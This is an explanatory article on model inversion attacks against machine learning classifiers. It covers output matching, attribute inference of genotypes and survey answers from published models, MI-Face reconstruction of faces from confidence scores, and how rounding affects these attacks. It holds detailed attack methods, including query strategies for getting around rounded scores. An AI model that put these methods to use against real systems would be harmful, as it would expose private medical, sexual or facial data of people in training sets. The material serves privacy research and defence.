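# Model inversion by output matching, and why APIs that return more detail leak more

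## What model inversion is and how output matching works

Model inversion is a family of privacy attacks on machine learning models. A model normally takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns an output, such as a name and a probability. In an inversion attack, someone who can see the outputs tries to reconstruct the input, or something resembling the model's training data. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) describes this as an attempt to "run the model backward".

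Model inversion attacks matter because many models handle material that people would not publish, such as faces, medical scans and private text. A company that offers such a model often keeps the training data and parameters private and sells access through an application programming interface (API), which takes inputs from outside programs and returns answers. Those answers can still reveal private material. In 2015, Matt Fredrikson and colleagues used a face recognition model's confidence scores to recover recognisable faces, and researchers have since extended the attack to text and graphs.

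Model inversion, broadly defined, means recovering a model's hidden input, or a representative of its training data, from what the model exposes. Definitions vary in scope. *Model Inversion Attacks* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) defines it as using a trained model and some prior knowledge to recover training data, or sensitive characteristics that the model represents. *On the Relationship between Model Quantization and Model Inversion Attacks* (Liu and Zhu, 2026) also counts recovering inputs that users send to a trained model.

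Two related attacks have different goals from model inversion. In membership inference, the attacker already has a record and wants to know whether it was in the training set. In model extraction, the attacker wants the model itself, either its parameters or a working copy. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes extraction as often a step towards other attacks.

### From an input to an exposed output

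Write the model as a function f that turns an input x into an output f(x). If the model is a classifier, its last layer computes one raw score for each class, the logit. A step called softmax then turns the logits z₁, z₂, …, zₖ into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₖ))

The results lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. The probability a classifier returns for a class is its confidence score.

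As an example, a toy model takes two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and assigns the pair to one of three classes using the logits (x₁, x₂, 0). If the hidden input is (2, 1), the exponentials of the logits are 7.389, 2.718 and 1, which sum to 11.107, so the probabilities are (0.665, 0.245, 0.090). Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding 5 to all three would not change the probabilities. But the toy model fixes its third logit at 0, so the full list of probabilities still determines the input.

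The exposed output is whatever the interface lets an outsider observe: a label, a set of scores, the log probabilities of a language model's possible next words, or one of the lists of numbers a model uses internally to represent a text or an image. An attacker with white-box access also has the model's structure and parameters, so they can compute gradients, which measure how a small change in the input would change each score. An attacker with black-box access can only send queries and read the answers. Wang and Luan divide black-box access into interfaces that return scores and label-only interfaces, which return only the top class.

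### The objective

The attacker fixes a target vector t, the output that a candidate input should reproduce, and looks for the x that makes the following sum as small as possible:

D(f(x), t) + λR(x)

D is a distance between the candidate's output and the target, often the squared difference summed over all entries. R penalizes implausible candidates. It represents the attacker's prior, which is an assumption about which inputs are likely. Attackers usually learn the prior from auxiliary data, meaning available data that resembles the private data. The weight λ sets how much mismatch the attacker will accept in exchange for plausibility. When λ is near zero, the search may settle on noise that happens to produce the right output. A very large λ makes the search return a generic face or sentence, whatever the target was.

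Before this formula was used for attacks, Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014) used it in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them* to study how much of a picture survives inside an image network. They started from random noise and followed the gradient for a few hundred steps or more. Their D was the squared distance between the two internal codes, divided by the squared length of the target code so that errors near the solution fell between 0 and 1. Their two simple, hand-made priors penalised extreme pixel values and abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. To set λ for the first prior, they calculated the penalty for an image with pixels at the edge of the natural range and scaled it to about 1, so that neither D nor the penalty would dominate.

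They also found that more than one picture can match the same code. From the 1,000-number code of a single photograph, the method produced five different pictures that were practically equivalent to the network. A colour photograph 200 pixels on a side holds 120,000 numbers, so a 1,000-number code normally leaves much of the picture undetermined, and R has to supply the rest.

Hand-made priors are too weak for deep classifiers. Zhou and colleagues report that, with these priors, a search over raw pixels degenerates into patterns that score highly but look meaningless to a viewer. Later attacks therefore search over a latent code z, a short list of numbers that a generator network G turns into a realistic image. The objective becomes D(f(G(z)), t) + λR(z), and every candidate looks like a face. The generator is a better prior the more closely its faces resemble the private ones. Some attackers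 skip the search and train an inverse model, a second network that maps exposed outputs back to inputs.

### One particular input, or a likeness of a class

The choice of t determines what the attacker tries to recover. *Adversarial Neural Network Inversion via Auxiliary Knowledge Alignment* (Yang, Chang and Liang, 2019) distinguishes two goals that share the same objective function. In the first, called data reconstruction, t is the output that the model returned for somebody's actual input. In the toy model, the attacker has the output (0.665, 0.245, 0.090) and wants the input (2, 1).

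In the second, training class inference, the attacker has not seen the model's output for any person, so they write the target themselves as a one-hot vector, with 1 for the chosen class and 0 everywhere else. For class 1 of the toy model, the target is (1, 0, 0). No input produces exactly this output. The first probability keeps getting closer to 1 as x₁ grows without limit, so without a prior the search would never stop.

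If the attacker assumes a standard normal prior, in which the features are independent and each follows a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, then R is half the squared length of x. D is −log p₁, the usual measure of mismatch with a one-hot target. With λ = 1, the search settles at about (0.52, −0.23), where class 1 has a probability of 0.48. With λ = 0.1, it settles at about (1.88, −0.65), where the probability is 0.81. Each point is a compromise between a high probability for class 1 and a high density under the prior, not an estimate of (2, 1).

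The harm a class representative does depends on what the classes are. If each class is one person, a good representative is a picture of that person, even if it matches no photograph in the training set. If the class is "cat", it reveals very little about any one cat. NIST describes inversion as producing images similar in meaning to the training images, without directly reconstructing them. *SoK* (2025), a benchmark study of data reconstruction, records the objection that a method limited to one representative per class falls short of true reconstruction. That objection is fair if the aim is to recover a training set, but it has less force for someone whose face is one of the classes.

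### What each kind of output leaves open

In the toy model, the first goal gets harder to reach as the interface returns less detail. If it returns the full probability vector, the attacker doesn't need to search. Dividing one probability by another cancels the sum in the softmax formula, so log(p₁/p₃) = x₁ and log(p₂/p₃) = x₂, and the attacker can calculate (2, 1) exactly. If the scores are rounded, the same two log ratios give an estimate.

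| Exposed output | What the attacker sees | What it gives |
|---|---|---|
| Full vector | 0.665…, 0.245…, 0.090… | (2, 1) exactly |
| Two decimals | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | about (2.01, 0.98) |
| One decimal | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | about (1.95, 0.69) |
| Top score only | 0.665… for class 1 | a curve that contains (2, 1) and (1.38, 0) |
| Label only | class 1 | every input with x₁ above both 0 and x₂ |

Rounding the scores to two decimals does almost nothing to protect the input. Across all score vectors that round to the same figures, x₁ stays between 1.95 and 2.07, and x₂ between 0.91 and 1.06. Rounding to one decimal widens these ranges to 1.47–2.71 and 0–1.61. Much of the widening comes from the smallest score, because it is the denominator of both ratios and rounding can shift it by 0.05, which is at least half its value.

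If the API instead returns only the top score, that score is still exact, but it gives one equation for two unknowns. The inputs that satisfy it form the curve x₁ = log(1 + exp(x₂)) + 0.687. Every point on the curve gives class 1 a probability of 0.665, so D is zero at all of them and only R distinguishes between them. Under the standard normal prior, the most plausible point is the one nearest the origin, about (1.18, −0.46). It matches everything the attacker saw and is more than five times as likely under the prior as the true input. But it is the wrong input, and it puts class 3 ahead of class 2, an error the withheld scores would have exposed. A better prior, learned from data in which x₂ tends to be positive, would have moved the guess closer to the truth by adding knowledge from outside the model. The result would still be a guess about this particular input.

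The label narrows the input only to a region that holds 37.5% of the probability under the same prior. *Finding Meaningful Distributions of ML Black-boxes under Forensic Investigation* (2023) reaches the usual conclusion that with labels alone, the task can be reduced to producing a representative sample for each class, and that even this requires background information about the training data. That is right when the attacker has a single label for an input they cannot change, but the situation can be very different with many labels.

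### Outputs as target and as feedback

An inversion attack uses the model's outputs in two ways. If the attacker has observed the model's response to an unknown input, that response is the target t. The attacker also queries the model and uses its responses as feedback to check whether the latest candidate improves on the last.

In class recovery, the attacker uses only the API's feedback. Suppose the attacker wants a high score for class 1 in the toy model and has reached the candidate (1, 0), which scores 0.576. Moving to (1.5, 0) raises the score to 0.691, so the attacker continues in that direction. If the API rounds to one decimal, a small step to (1.1, 0) doesn't change the returned score, since 0.576 and 0.600 both round to 0.6, but the longer step still raises it to 0.7. A label-only interface returns "class 1" at all three points. The attacker then has to find points where the label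 changes and infer the boundary from them, which takes more queries. *Robust Privacy* (2026) identifies the output's sensitivity to small input changes as a key enabler of the attacks, because a search can follow the resulting changes in the score or label.

When an API removes digits from a victim's stored response, those digits are missing from the target that the attacker tries to match. Removing digits from the feedback only makes the search slower or clumsier, and the attacker can often compensate with longer steps or more queries. White-box attackers do not need the API's feedback because they can run the model themselves at full precision.

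### Information in one answer and in many

A result from information theory, the data-processing inequality, makes part of this exact. Let X be the hidden input, Y the model's full output, and Z any coarser version computed from Y alone, by rounding, truncating or adding random noise. Then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Coarsening an output cannot add information about the input. No later cleverness gets round this, since anything the attacker computes from Z is itself a further processing of Y.

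The inequality compares a coarse answer with the full answer to the same query, but it doesn't limit how many answers the attacker can collect. Suppose the interface returns only labels, but lets the attacker shift the hidden input by known amounts before the toy model runs. The attacker lowers x₂ by 10, which rules out class 2, and lowers x₁ by some amount a. The label is then class 1 if x₁ is greater than a, and class 3 if it is smaller. If the attacker assumes that x₁ lies between −4 and 4 and always sets a to the midpoint of the remaining range, each label halves that range, and ten labels narrow it to a width of 0.008. Ten more do the same for x₂. Each label carries at most 1.58 bits because there are only three classes, yet twenty labels locate the hidden input more tightly than a full vector rounded to two decimals.

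The inequality still holds. Liu and Zhu apply it to the full record of queries and responses, plus any auxiliary data, and show that the information in this record limits how faithfully any attack can reconstruct the input. The record grows with every query. NIST traces data reconstruction to a similar effect in statistics, where Dinur and Nissim recovered individual records from aggregate figures. Their original attack needed exponentially many queries, and later researchers reduced this to a polynomial number.

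Extra answers can recover digits missing from a response only if they depend on the hidden input. If the attacker has one stored response and cannot query that input again, further queries can only show how the model behaves, and so how to interpret the response.

Liu and Zhu describe other limits of the argument. Their bound applies to reconstructing a specific input, whereas a class representative need not be close to any original. The data-processing inequality also does not cover changes inside the model. Rounding a finished score is processing of the output, but storing a network's weights and internal values at lower precision changes the computation that produces the score, and the new output need not be a coarser version of the old one. On a palmprint classifier, they estimated that the mutual information between inputs and predicted class hardly changed at 8 or 6 bits but fell from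 3.769 to 2.656 nats at 4 bits (a nat is about 1.44 bits). They measured this drop on one model, and the inequality does not guarantee it for others. Information also only limits how much an attack can recover, and a weak search may recover much less.

### Measuring success

In the toy model, anyone can see the error by comparing (1.18, −0.46) with (2, 1). For faces, researchers usually report attack accuracy, the share of reconstructions that a separate classifier assigns to the intended person or class. The classifier is used in place of a human judge and is not always a good substitute.

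In *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation*, Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025) point out that researchers normally train the evaluating classifier on the same private data, and for the same task, as the model under attack, so the two may make the same mistakes. Ho and colleagues instead showed each reconstruction to Gemini 2.0, a general-purpose Google model that accepts images, beside four real photographs of the target, and asked whether they showed the same person. For one standard attack on a face classifier, the attack accuracy was 91.39% with the usual evaluator and 28.37% with Gemini. Across 27 set-ups, the accuracy measured with Gemini never reached 80%, although published accuracies for some of the attacks exceed 90%.

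To find the cause, they ran reconstructions that had failed the identity check through the usual evaluator, which still assigned 89.04% of them to the target person. When unrelated photographs were paired with names at random, it matched only 0.94%. So the search had found patterns that make classifiers more likely to choose a name without making the image resemble that person, and these patterns worked across classifiers. Gemini also makes mistakes. On real photographs, it accepted 93.84% of matching pairs and 4.41% of mismatched ones. Errors of that size would not explain a gap of 63 percentage points, though Gemini's error rate might be higher on reconstructions because they look stranger than photographs.

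The usual evaluator can also err the other way. Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, attacked a face classifier trained to resist adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause mistakes. The standard evaluator gave the reconstructions an attack accuracy of 0.430. An evaluator also trained to resist such inputs gave the same images 0.901. Smith and colleagues rightly treat neither figure as the truth, but a gap that wide means attack accuracies are comparable only when the evaluator is the same, and even then a defence may have changed which features the evaluator picks up. Shumaker, Carpenter and colleagues (2025), in *An Automated, Scalable Machine Learning Model Inversion Assessment Pipeline*, trained their evaluator on data that did not overlap with the target model's training set. That removes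 one reason the two classifiers might make the same mistakes, though they still learn the same task.

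## Survey answers inferred from published decision trees

Some models make predictions from short records, such as a patient's chart or a set of survey answers. An attacker may already know most of a person's record and want only the missing answer. If that answer has only a few possible values, the attacker can try them all, without gradients or a generator. Researchers call this form of model inversion "attribute inference."

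*Privacy in Pharmacogenetics* (Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues, 2014) introduced the attack in a study of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. The right dose can differ tenfold between patients. Too little can lead to a stroke, and too much to uncontrolled bleeding. Two genes, VKORC1 and CYP2C9, explain part of the difference, so medical researchers fit linear models that predict the dose from a patient's genotype, age, height, weight and other details. They often publish the model but keep the patient records private.

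The attacker has the model, some of the patient's background details and the dose that eventually suited the patient, and wants the genotype. The attacker also knows how common each value of each feature is and how large the model's errors tend to be. For each possible genotype v, the attacker completes the record, runs the model and computes

score(v) = p(v) × fit(y, f(v, known features))

Here p(v) is the prior, the share of patients with genotype v. The fit measures how likely the model is to miss the true dose y by as much as it did with that genotype as input. The attacker guesses the genotype with the highest score. If other features are also unknown, the attacker first sums each genotype's scores over all possible values of those features.

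In an invented example, 60% of patients carry variant A and 40% carry variant B. For one patient, the model predicts 35 mg a week with A and 22 mg with B. The patient takes 20 mg, and the model's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 mg. Relative to a perfect prediction, the fit is 0.32 for A and 0.98 for B. Multiplying each fit by the variant's frequency gives scores of 0.19 and 0.39, so the attacker guesses B although it is rarer. This is output matching with only two candidates. The negative logarithm of the score is a squared mismatch in dose plus a penalty for rare genotypes, which is D + λR with λ = 1.

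On real patients, the attack predicted VKORC1 correctly up to 58% of the time, against 36% for always choosing the most common variant. A regression trained to predict the gene did only about 5 percentage points better than the attack. For CYP2C9, neither method beat the 75% accuracy of always choosing the most common variant. The attacker was inverting a linear model, and linear models predict CYP2C9 badly whether they are inverted or trained to predict it directly.

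### Adding the record counts

Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart tried this method on decision trees from BigML, a service where customers train models and share them in a marketplace. Their 2015 paper, *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*, also contains the face attack. A decision tree sorts records through a series of questions, and each route from the first question to a prediction is called a path.

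Owners could offer black-box or white-box access to a tree. White-box access included the number of training records on each path. Both came with the overall frequency of each answer and a confusion matrix, a table of how often the tree predicts each outcome for each true outcome.

The black-box attacker uses the warfarin method, with the confusion matrix supplying the fit. The white-box attacker can use the counts instead. Let S be the set of paths that agree with everything the attacker knows about a person. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a sensitive answer v given S is proportional to p(v) × Pr(S | v), and the counts give an estimate of the second factor:

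score(v) = p(v) × (records on paths that fit v and the known answers) / (records on all paths that fit v)

The paper prints the two sums with the same limits, so they would cancel and leave only the prior. The formula works if the lower sum covers the whole tree.

As an example, take an invented tree that predicts whether 100 survey respondents order their steak rare or medium. It asks first whether they smoke and then whether they have cheated on a partner, which gives four paths:

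| | Cheated: Yes | Cheated: No |
|---|---|---|
| Smokers | 12 records | 8 records |
| Non-smokers | 8 records | 72 records |

Only the path for smokers who answered "Yes" to the cheating question ends in "rare". Ten respondents order rare steak, and the tree predicts seven of them correctly. The attacker knows that one respondent smokes and orders rare steak, and wants to know whether that person has cheated.

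Without the counts, the attacker tries both answers. "Yes" produces the prediction "rare" and scores 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14. "No" produces "medium" and scores 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, so the attacker guesses "No". With the counts, "Yes" scores 0.2 × 12/20 = 0.12 and "No" scores 0.8 × 8/80 = 0.08, which makes "Yes" 60% likely. "Yes" is the better guess because seven of the smokers who order rare steak said "Yes" and at most three said "No".

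Every path in this tree includes the sensitive question, so the priors cancel and the attacker compares 12 with 8. The estimator does worse on a tree where fewer paths include the question. If all 80 non-smokers went straight to a prediction, their path would fit both answers, and the lower sums would become 92 and 88. The scores would be 0.026 for "Yes" and 0.073 for "No", so the attacker would guess "No" even though the two smokers' counts still clearly show "Yes".

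### A few people, named with confidence

Fredrikson and colleagues attacked decision trees built on two public surveys, so they could check every guess. The news site FiveThirtyEight had commissioned the first in 2014 to see whether people who take risks like their steak rare. They tried to infer how 332 respondents had answered the question "Have you ever cheated on your significant other?" From the second, the General Social Survey of US residents, they used 16,127 responses and tried to infer whether each person had watched an X-rated film in the past year.

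Precision is the share of the attacker's "Yes" guesses that are right. Recall is the share of the true "Yes" answers that the attacker finds.

| Survey | Attacker | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiveThirtyEight | Without counts | 85.7% | 21.1% | 85.8% |
| FiveThirtyEight | With counts | 100% | 21.1% | 86.4% |
| FiveThirtyEight | Always guesses "No" | none | 0% | 82.9% |
| General Social Survey | Without counts | 38.8% | 1.0% | 80.0% |
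| General Social Survey | With counts | 100% | 0.7% | 80.3% |
| General Social Survey | Always guesses "No" | none | 0% | 82.0% |

Converted to numbers of people, the percentages imply that 57 of the FiveThirtyEight respondents had said "Yes". The attacker named 14 people without the counts and was right about 12, but named only 12 with the counts and was right about all of them. The whole gain in precision therefore came from dropping two wrong names. The change was larger on the General Social Survey, where the attacker went from naming roughly 80 people, about 50 of them wrongly, to naming about 22 correctly, out of about 3,200 who had said "Yes".

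On that survey, the attack's printed accuracy is lower than the 82.0% printed for always guessing "No". The two figures can't both be right if the attacker never wrongly guessed "Yes", because each correct "Yes" would then raise accuracy above that of always guessing "No". The other rows imply that always guessing "No" would be right about 80.2% of the time, so the 82.0% is probably a misprint. Even compared with 80.2%, the attack improves accuracy by only about a tenth of a percentage point.

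Twelve correct guesses out of 12 do not prove that the attack is never wrong, because an attack with a true precision of 78% would produce such a run about one time in 20. For 22 out of 22, the corresponding precision is 87%. Luck is not a plausible explanation, since 12 FiveThirtyEight respondents chosen at random would include only about two who had said "Yes". The attack missed most of the respondents who had said "Yes", but the attacker had good grounds for confidence about the few it did find, which an average over all respondents does not show.

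### The imputation objection

Someone who learns that smoking causes cancer can infer something about a smoker's health without seeing the smoker's medical file. Attribute inference may do nothing more than this. Frank McSherry, who helped to develop differential privacy, replied to the attacks in a 2016 blog post, "Statistical inference considered harmful". He distinguishes between secrets that people can keep by withholding their data and facts that others can infer anyway. *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2016) makes the similar point that the correlations in a model that generalises hold for the whole population, regardless of who supplied the training data.

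The warfarin results largely fit this objection. The attack on VKORC1 was only 3 percentage points more accurate for the 2,644 patients in the training set than for 853 patients outside it. The gap persisted when Fredrikson and colleagues split the data in other ways, but most of the 22-point gain came from the general relationship between gene and dose.

They also tried differential privacy, which adds random noise so that one person's record can change the result only slightly. Enough noise stopped the attack, but it also made the model worse at choosing doses, because the attack exploited the same relationship that doctors need to set the dose. In simulated trials, the risk of death and other bad outcomes rose to as much as 1.26 times the risk under standard fixed dosing.

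The results on the BigML trees are harder to attribute to facts about the whole population. Shmatikov's *Privacy in the Year 2027* defines a privacy breach as the gap between what a model lets someone infer about a member of the training set and about anyone else in the population. To measure that gap, Fredrikson and colleagues trained 100 new trees on random halves of the data and attacked people in both halves. Being in the training half raised precision by as much as 70% and recall by as much as 20%, whereas a fact about the population would have helped the attacker equally with both halves.

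The paper also reports a 593-fold gain in precision on the FiveThirtyEight survey. That would mean a precision below 0.2% for people outside the training set, far worse than random guessing, so the smaller figure is more credible. Some gap between people inside and outside the training set is plausible, because the survey had only 332 people. A tree trained to predict the infidelity answer directly recovered 98.6% of the "Yes" answers in the survey, which suggests that it had nearly memorised them.

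Larger datasets gave a different result. Jayaraman and Evans (2022), in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, compared attribute inference with imputation, which uses similar records to fill in a missing answer from the known ones, without access to the model. They trained neural networks on 50,000 hospital records and on 50,000 census records. They found that the earlier black-box attacks did no better than imputation and that the risk was the same for people inside and outside the training set.

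In one test, the attacker had to pick the 100 patients most likely to be Hispanic from 10,000 training records, 28% of which belonged to Hispanic patients. The table gives the share of those picks that were right. The last two columns combine imputation with information from the model.

| Similar records the attacker holds | Imputation alone | With confidence scores | With white-box access |
|---|---|---|---|
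| 5,000 | 62% | 60% | 64% |
| 500 | 39% | 42% | 51% |
| 50 | 24% | 33% | 50% |

The white-box attack used records with known answers to find the ten neurons, or internal units, whose activity best tracked Hispanic ethnicity, then ranked patients by a weighted average of that activity. This doubles the hit rate for an attacker with only 50 similar records, because the model makes up for the missing auxiliary data, but adds almost nothing for an attacker with 5,000.

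The attack leaks knowledge of the population. When Jayaraman and Evans removed the most exposed patients from the training set, about 39 per run, and retrained the model, the attack worked almost as well. They do not conclude that such a leak is harmless. *Individual Privacy vs Population Privacy* (2010) had already argued that publishing previously unknown facts about a population can compromise the individuals in it. It adds that a false belief about someone can do as much damage as a true one, which matters for the roughly 50 people wrongly named by the black-box attack on the General Social Survey.

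The member gap shows whether taking part in the survey added to a respondent's risk, and the comparison with imputation shows whether publishing the model added to everyone else's. The BigML study provides good evidence about the risk from taking part but less about the risk from publication, because the only attackers without a model in its comparison guessed at random or always said "No", and neither had similar records to learn from.

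### Scores compared with labels

The extra detail in the tree counts made an attack more precise, but confidence scores seem to matter less for attribute inference. *Are Your Sensitive Attributes Private?* (Mehnaz, Dibbo and colleagues, 2022) presents two black-box attacks, one that uses confidence scores and one that uses only labels. Both require the attacker to know the person's true outcome and their other answers.

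In the score-based attack, the attacker submits the record once with each possible sensitive value and expects the model to perform best on the version that was in its training data. If only one value makes the model predict the true outcome, the attacker chooses it. If several do, the attacker chooses the one with the highest confidence score. If none does, the attacker chooses the one whose wrong prediction has the lowest confidence score.

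Labels are enough whenever exactly one value gives the true outcome. The label-only attack also indirectly uses the model's confusion matrix. Mehnaz and colleagues tested both attacks on decision trees and neural networks trained on three datasets, including the two surveys from the BigML study, and found that labels worked about as well as scores. Rounding an API's scores or adding noise to them would therefore do nothing to stop the label-only attack.

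How well either attack works depends on the measure used. Jayaraman and Evans wrote their own version of the score-based attack and used it to infer race, which had seven possible values, from the census model. It was right 6% of the time, while always guessing the most common value was right 78% of the time. Mehnaz and colleagues object to accuracy as a measure because it rewards an attacker who never looks for rare answers. They prefer measures on which always guessing the most common value scores zero.

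The scores also did badly in a search for rare answers. When Jayaraman and Evans ranked the hospital patients by the model's confidence alone, 28% of the top 100 were Hispanic, the same as in a random draw. Labels may work as well as scores in attribute inference partly because the scores added so little.

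## Faces recovered from a recognition model's confidence scores

An attacker can try every possible answer to a survey question, but there are too many possible photographs to try them all. The pictures in the AT&T Laboratories Cambridge face database measure 92 by 112 pixels, so each has 10,304 brightness values. In a 2015 paper, Fredrikson and colleagues used an algorithm called MI-Face to search the possible images. The attacker knows only a name that the model can return and wants a picture of that person.

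The database contains ten black-and-white photographs of each of 40 people, with varied lighting and expressions. Fredrikson and colleagues trained three models on seven photographs per person and kept the other three for testing. The simplest, softmax regression, has no hidden layers and computes each person's logit as a weighted sum of the pixels. The multilayer perceptron has one hidden layer of 3,000 units. The stacked denoising autoencoder has two hidden layers, of 1,000 and 300 units, which learn to compress an image so that the model can rebuild it. Softmax regression misidentified 7.5% of faces, the perceptron 4.2% and the autoencoder 3.3%.

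### The MI-Face search

The algorithm has five steps:

1. Start from a blank image, with every pixel at 0.
2. Compute the cost, which is 1 minus the model's confidence score for the target person.
3. Find the gradient of the cost and move each pixel against it, by 0.1 times its slope.
4. Clean the image, if the model calls for it.
5. Repeat up to 5,000 times. Stop early if the new cost is no lower than the worst of the previous 100, or if the confidence is high enough, and return the image with the lowest cost.

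The paper sets the last threshold at 0.99, but its code and text give different rules for applying it. As written, the code stops once the cost is 0.99 or less. The cost is already 0.975 when confidence is split evenly among 40 people, so the intended rule was probably to stop at a confidence of 0.99.

The main attack's cost function is the D of the general objective, and there is no R. The algorithm allows an extra term, which is zero in this attack, but Fredrikson and colleagues used it in a second attack that sharpens a blurred face.

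Softmax regression gives up a face even without a prior, and its gradient shows why. If wⱼ is the list of pixel weights for person j and pⱼ is that person's current score, the slope of the target's score is

∇pₜ = pₜ × (wₜ − Σⱼ pⱼwⱼ)

Each step therefore adds the target's weights to the image and subtracts an average of everyone's weights. If training starts with all weights at zero, each person's weights are a sum of training photographs, with that person's pictures added and other people's subtracted, so the search builds its image from the training set. The search took 5.6 steps on average, or 1.4 seconds.

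Recovering a face from the perceptron took about 3,100 steps and 22 minutes. For the autoencoder, Fredrikson and colleagues searched over the values of the first hidden layer instead of the pixels. After every step, they decoded these values into an image, denoised and sharpened it, and encoded it again. This search took about 4,700 steps and 12 minutes, and it only works for an attacker who can look inside the model.

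### Matching the reconstructions to people

To test whether the images were recognisable, Fredrikson and colleagues hired workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. Each worker saw a reconstruction beside five real photographs and either picked the matching person or said the person was not among them. The target was among the five in 80% of the tests.

For the softmax model, workers gave the right answer 75% of the time overall, and they identified the target in up to 87% of the tests that included the target. Guessing among six options would be right 17% of the time. The perceptron produced a faint outline of a face and the autoencoder a blurrier one, though workers still did at least twice as well as chance with both. These two models were better than the softmax model at recognising faces but gave worse reconstructions.

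The paper's introduction gives higher figures for the softmax model, above 80% on average and close to 95% for "skilled" workers, defined as those who completed at least five of the tasks and got at least 75% right. Selecting people for their success at a task inflates their success rate, so the lower figure of 75% is fairer.

Using human judges avoids the risk that an evaluating classifier shares the target model's mistakes. But the line-up was fairly easy because the wrong faces were drawn at random from the database, so glasses or a beard might have been enough to settle the match. The test shows that the images carried information about particular people, but not that a stranger could pick those people out of a crowd.

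### Estimating the gradient from scores alone

So far the attacker has had the model's parameters, but a black-box attacker can estimate the gradient from the scores, one pixel at a time. Suppose the target's score is 0.31200. The attacker brightens one pixel by 0.01 and the API returns 0.31206. The attacker then sets the pixel to 0.01 below its original value and gets 0.31194. The score changed by 0.00012 over a distance of 0.02, so the slope for that pixel is about 0.006.

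This takes two queries per pixel, or 20,608 for one gradient. Fredrikson and colleagues put the time at about 70 milliseconds per query, so each step takes about 24 minutes. The times in the table are that figure multiplied by the number of steps each model needed. The prices use Amazon's charge of $0.10 per 1,000 predictions, as reported in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016).

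| Model | Average steps | Queries per face | Time | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax regression | 5.6 | 115,000 | 2.2 hours | $12 |
| Multilayer perceptron | 3,096 | 64 million | 52 days | $6,400 |
| Stacked autoencoder | 4,729 | 97 million | 79 days | $9,700 |

The last two times match the paper's own estimate of 50 to 80 days. The autoencoder's figure is less reliable because its step count comes from the search over hidden values, which a black-box attacker could not run. Fredrikson and colleagues did carry out the softmax attack with estimated gradients, and the faces looked identical to those from the white-box attack. Each face took about a minute, or roughly half a millisecond per query, so that run can't have included the delay of a remote API.

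Tramèr and colleagues recovered the same faces with fewer queries. They first copied the softmax model by sending it 41,216 queries and fitting a second model to the answers. The queries would take under an hour, and the fitting took ten hours. They then ran the white-box attack on the copy and recovered all 40 faces, which were visually indistinguishable from those recovered from the original. They estimated that the direct attack would need 20 times as many queries, but they had counted only one gradient step per face. At the 5.6 steps in the 2015 paper, it would need more than 100 times as many.

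Copying takes fewer queries because it uses every score the API returns, while the direct attack reads one score from each answer and ignores the other 39. In principle, copying could take even fewer. As in the toy model, the logarithm of the ratio of two softmax scores is the difference between two logits, which here is a weighted sum of pixels. With unrounded scores, 10,305 well-chosen queries would determine all those sums exactly. That is half as many as a single numerical gradient requires, and it would expose all 40 people.

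### The rounding test

Fredrikson and colleagues suggested that an API could protect the faces by rounding its scores. They repeated the black-box attack on the softmax model with scores rounded to the nearest 0.001, 0.005, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. The attack produced no recognisable face at 0.05 and no image at 0.1.

Rounding hides the effect of small steps, as in the toy model. When the API rounds to 0.001, the scores 0.31194 and 0.31206 from the one-pixel example above both become 0.312, so the estimated slope is zero.

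The attack may have failed completely when scores were rounded to the nearest 0.1 because of where the search starts. If the model divides its confidence about evenly on a blank image, each of the 40 people starts with a score near 0.025. Rounding to the nearest 0.1 turns any score below 0.05 into 0, so changing one pixel slightly leaves the score at 0 and the attacker can't tell which changes help. Rounding to the nearest 0.05 lowers the cutoff to 0.025, so changing any one of a few pixels might push the score over it. The API would then report an increase of 0.05, far more than the real change.

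Fredrikson and colleagues conclude in the abstract of their 2015 paper that owners can avoid such attacks with "negligible degradation to utility". Their experiment doesn't fully support this, because they ran the same algorithm on rounded scores and, as they acknowledge, did not test whether an attacker could adapt to the rounding.

An attacker can try to get around rounding by changing many pixels at once. Brightening one pixel with a slope of 0.006 by 0.1 raises the score by only 0.0006. Brightening a hundred such pixels by the same amount raises it by about 0.06, from 0.312 to 0.372, so an API that rounds to the nearest 0.05 would return 0.35 instead of 0.30. The attacker learns the slope of the group rather than of each pixel, which may be enough to start reconstructing a face.

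An attacker can also copy the model. Tramèr and colleagues tested their copying attack with rounded scores on softmax models trained on other datasets. Rounding to four or five decimals had no effect. Rounding to two or three weakened the attack, but it still copied the models far better than an attack that used only labels. Two decimals means steps of 0.01, finer than the 0.05 steps at which MI-Face failed, and neither paper tried an adapted attack on the face model at 0.05. The rounding result on the face model is therefore good evidence that rounding stops MI-Face as published, but weak evidence that it would stop an attacker who knows the scores are rounded. Later studies have tested other changes to the returned scores against attackers who adapt to them.

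### Why pixel search failed on deeper networks

MI-Face did not work well on the convolutional networks that came to dominate image recognition, which pass small filters across a picture in many successive layers. *Deep Models Under the GAN* (2017) calls model inversion "notoriously ineffective" against them. In *The Secret Revealer*, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2019) ran the 2015 attack, with full white-box access, on three face recognition networks trained on 30,000 photographs of 1,000 people. Its attack accuracy was 0% on all three, and at most 1% when the search started from a blurred photograph of the target.

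The attack reached 40% on a small network that reads handwritten digits. On a larger network that classifies chest X-rays it reached 14%, which is what guessing among seven classes would give.

Zhang and colleagues report that the face networks under attack assigned the meaningless images to the intended people. They blame both a search that gets stuck in local minima, where no small change improves the match, and a problem with too many solutions. The second explanation fits better, since the searches did find images that matched the intended output.

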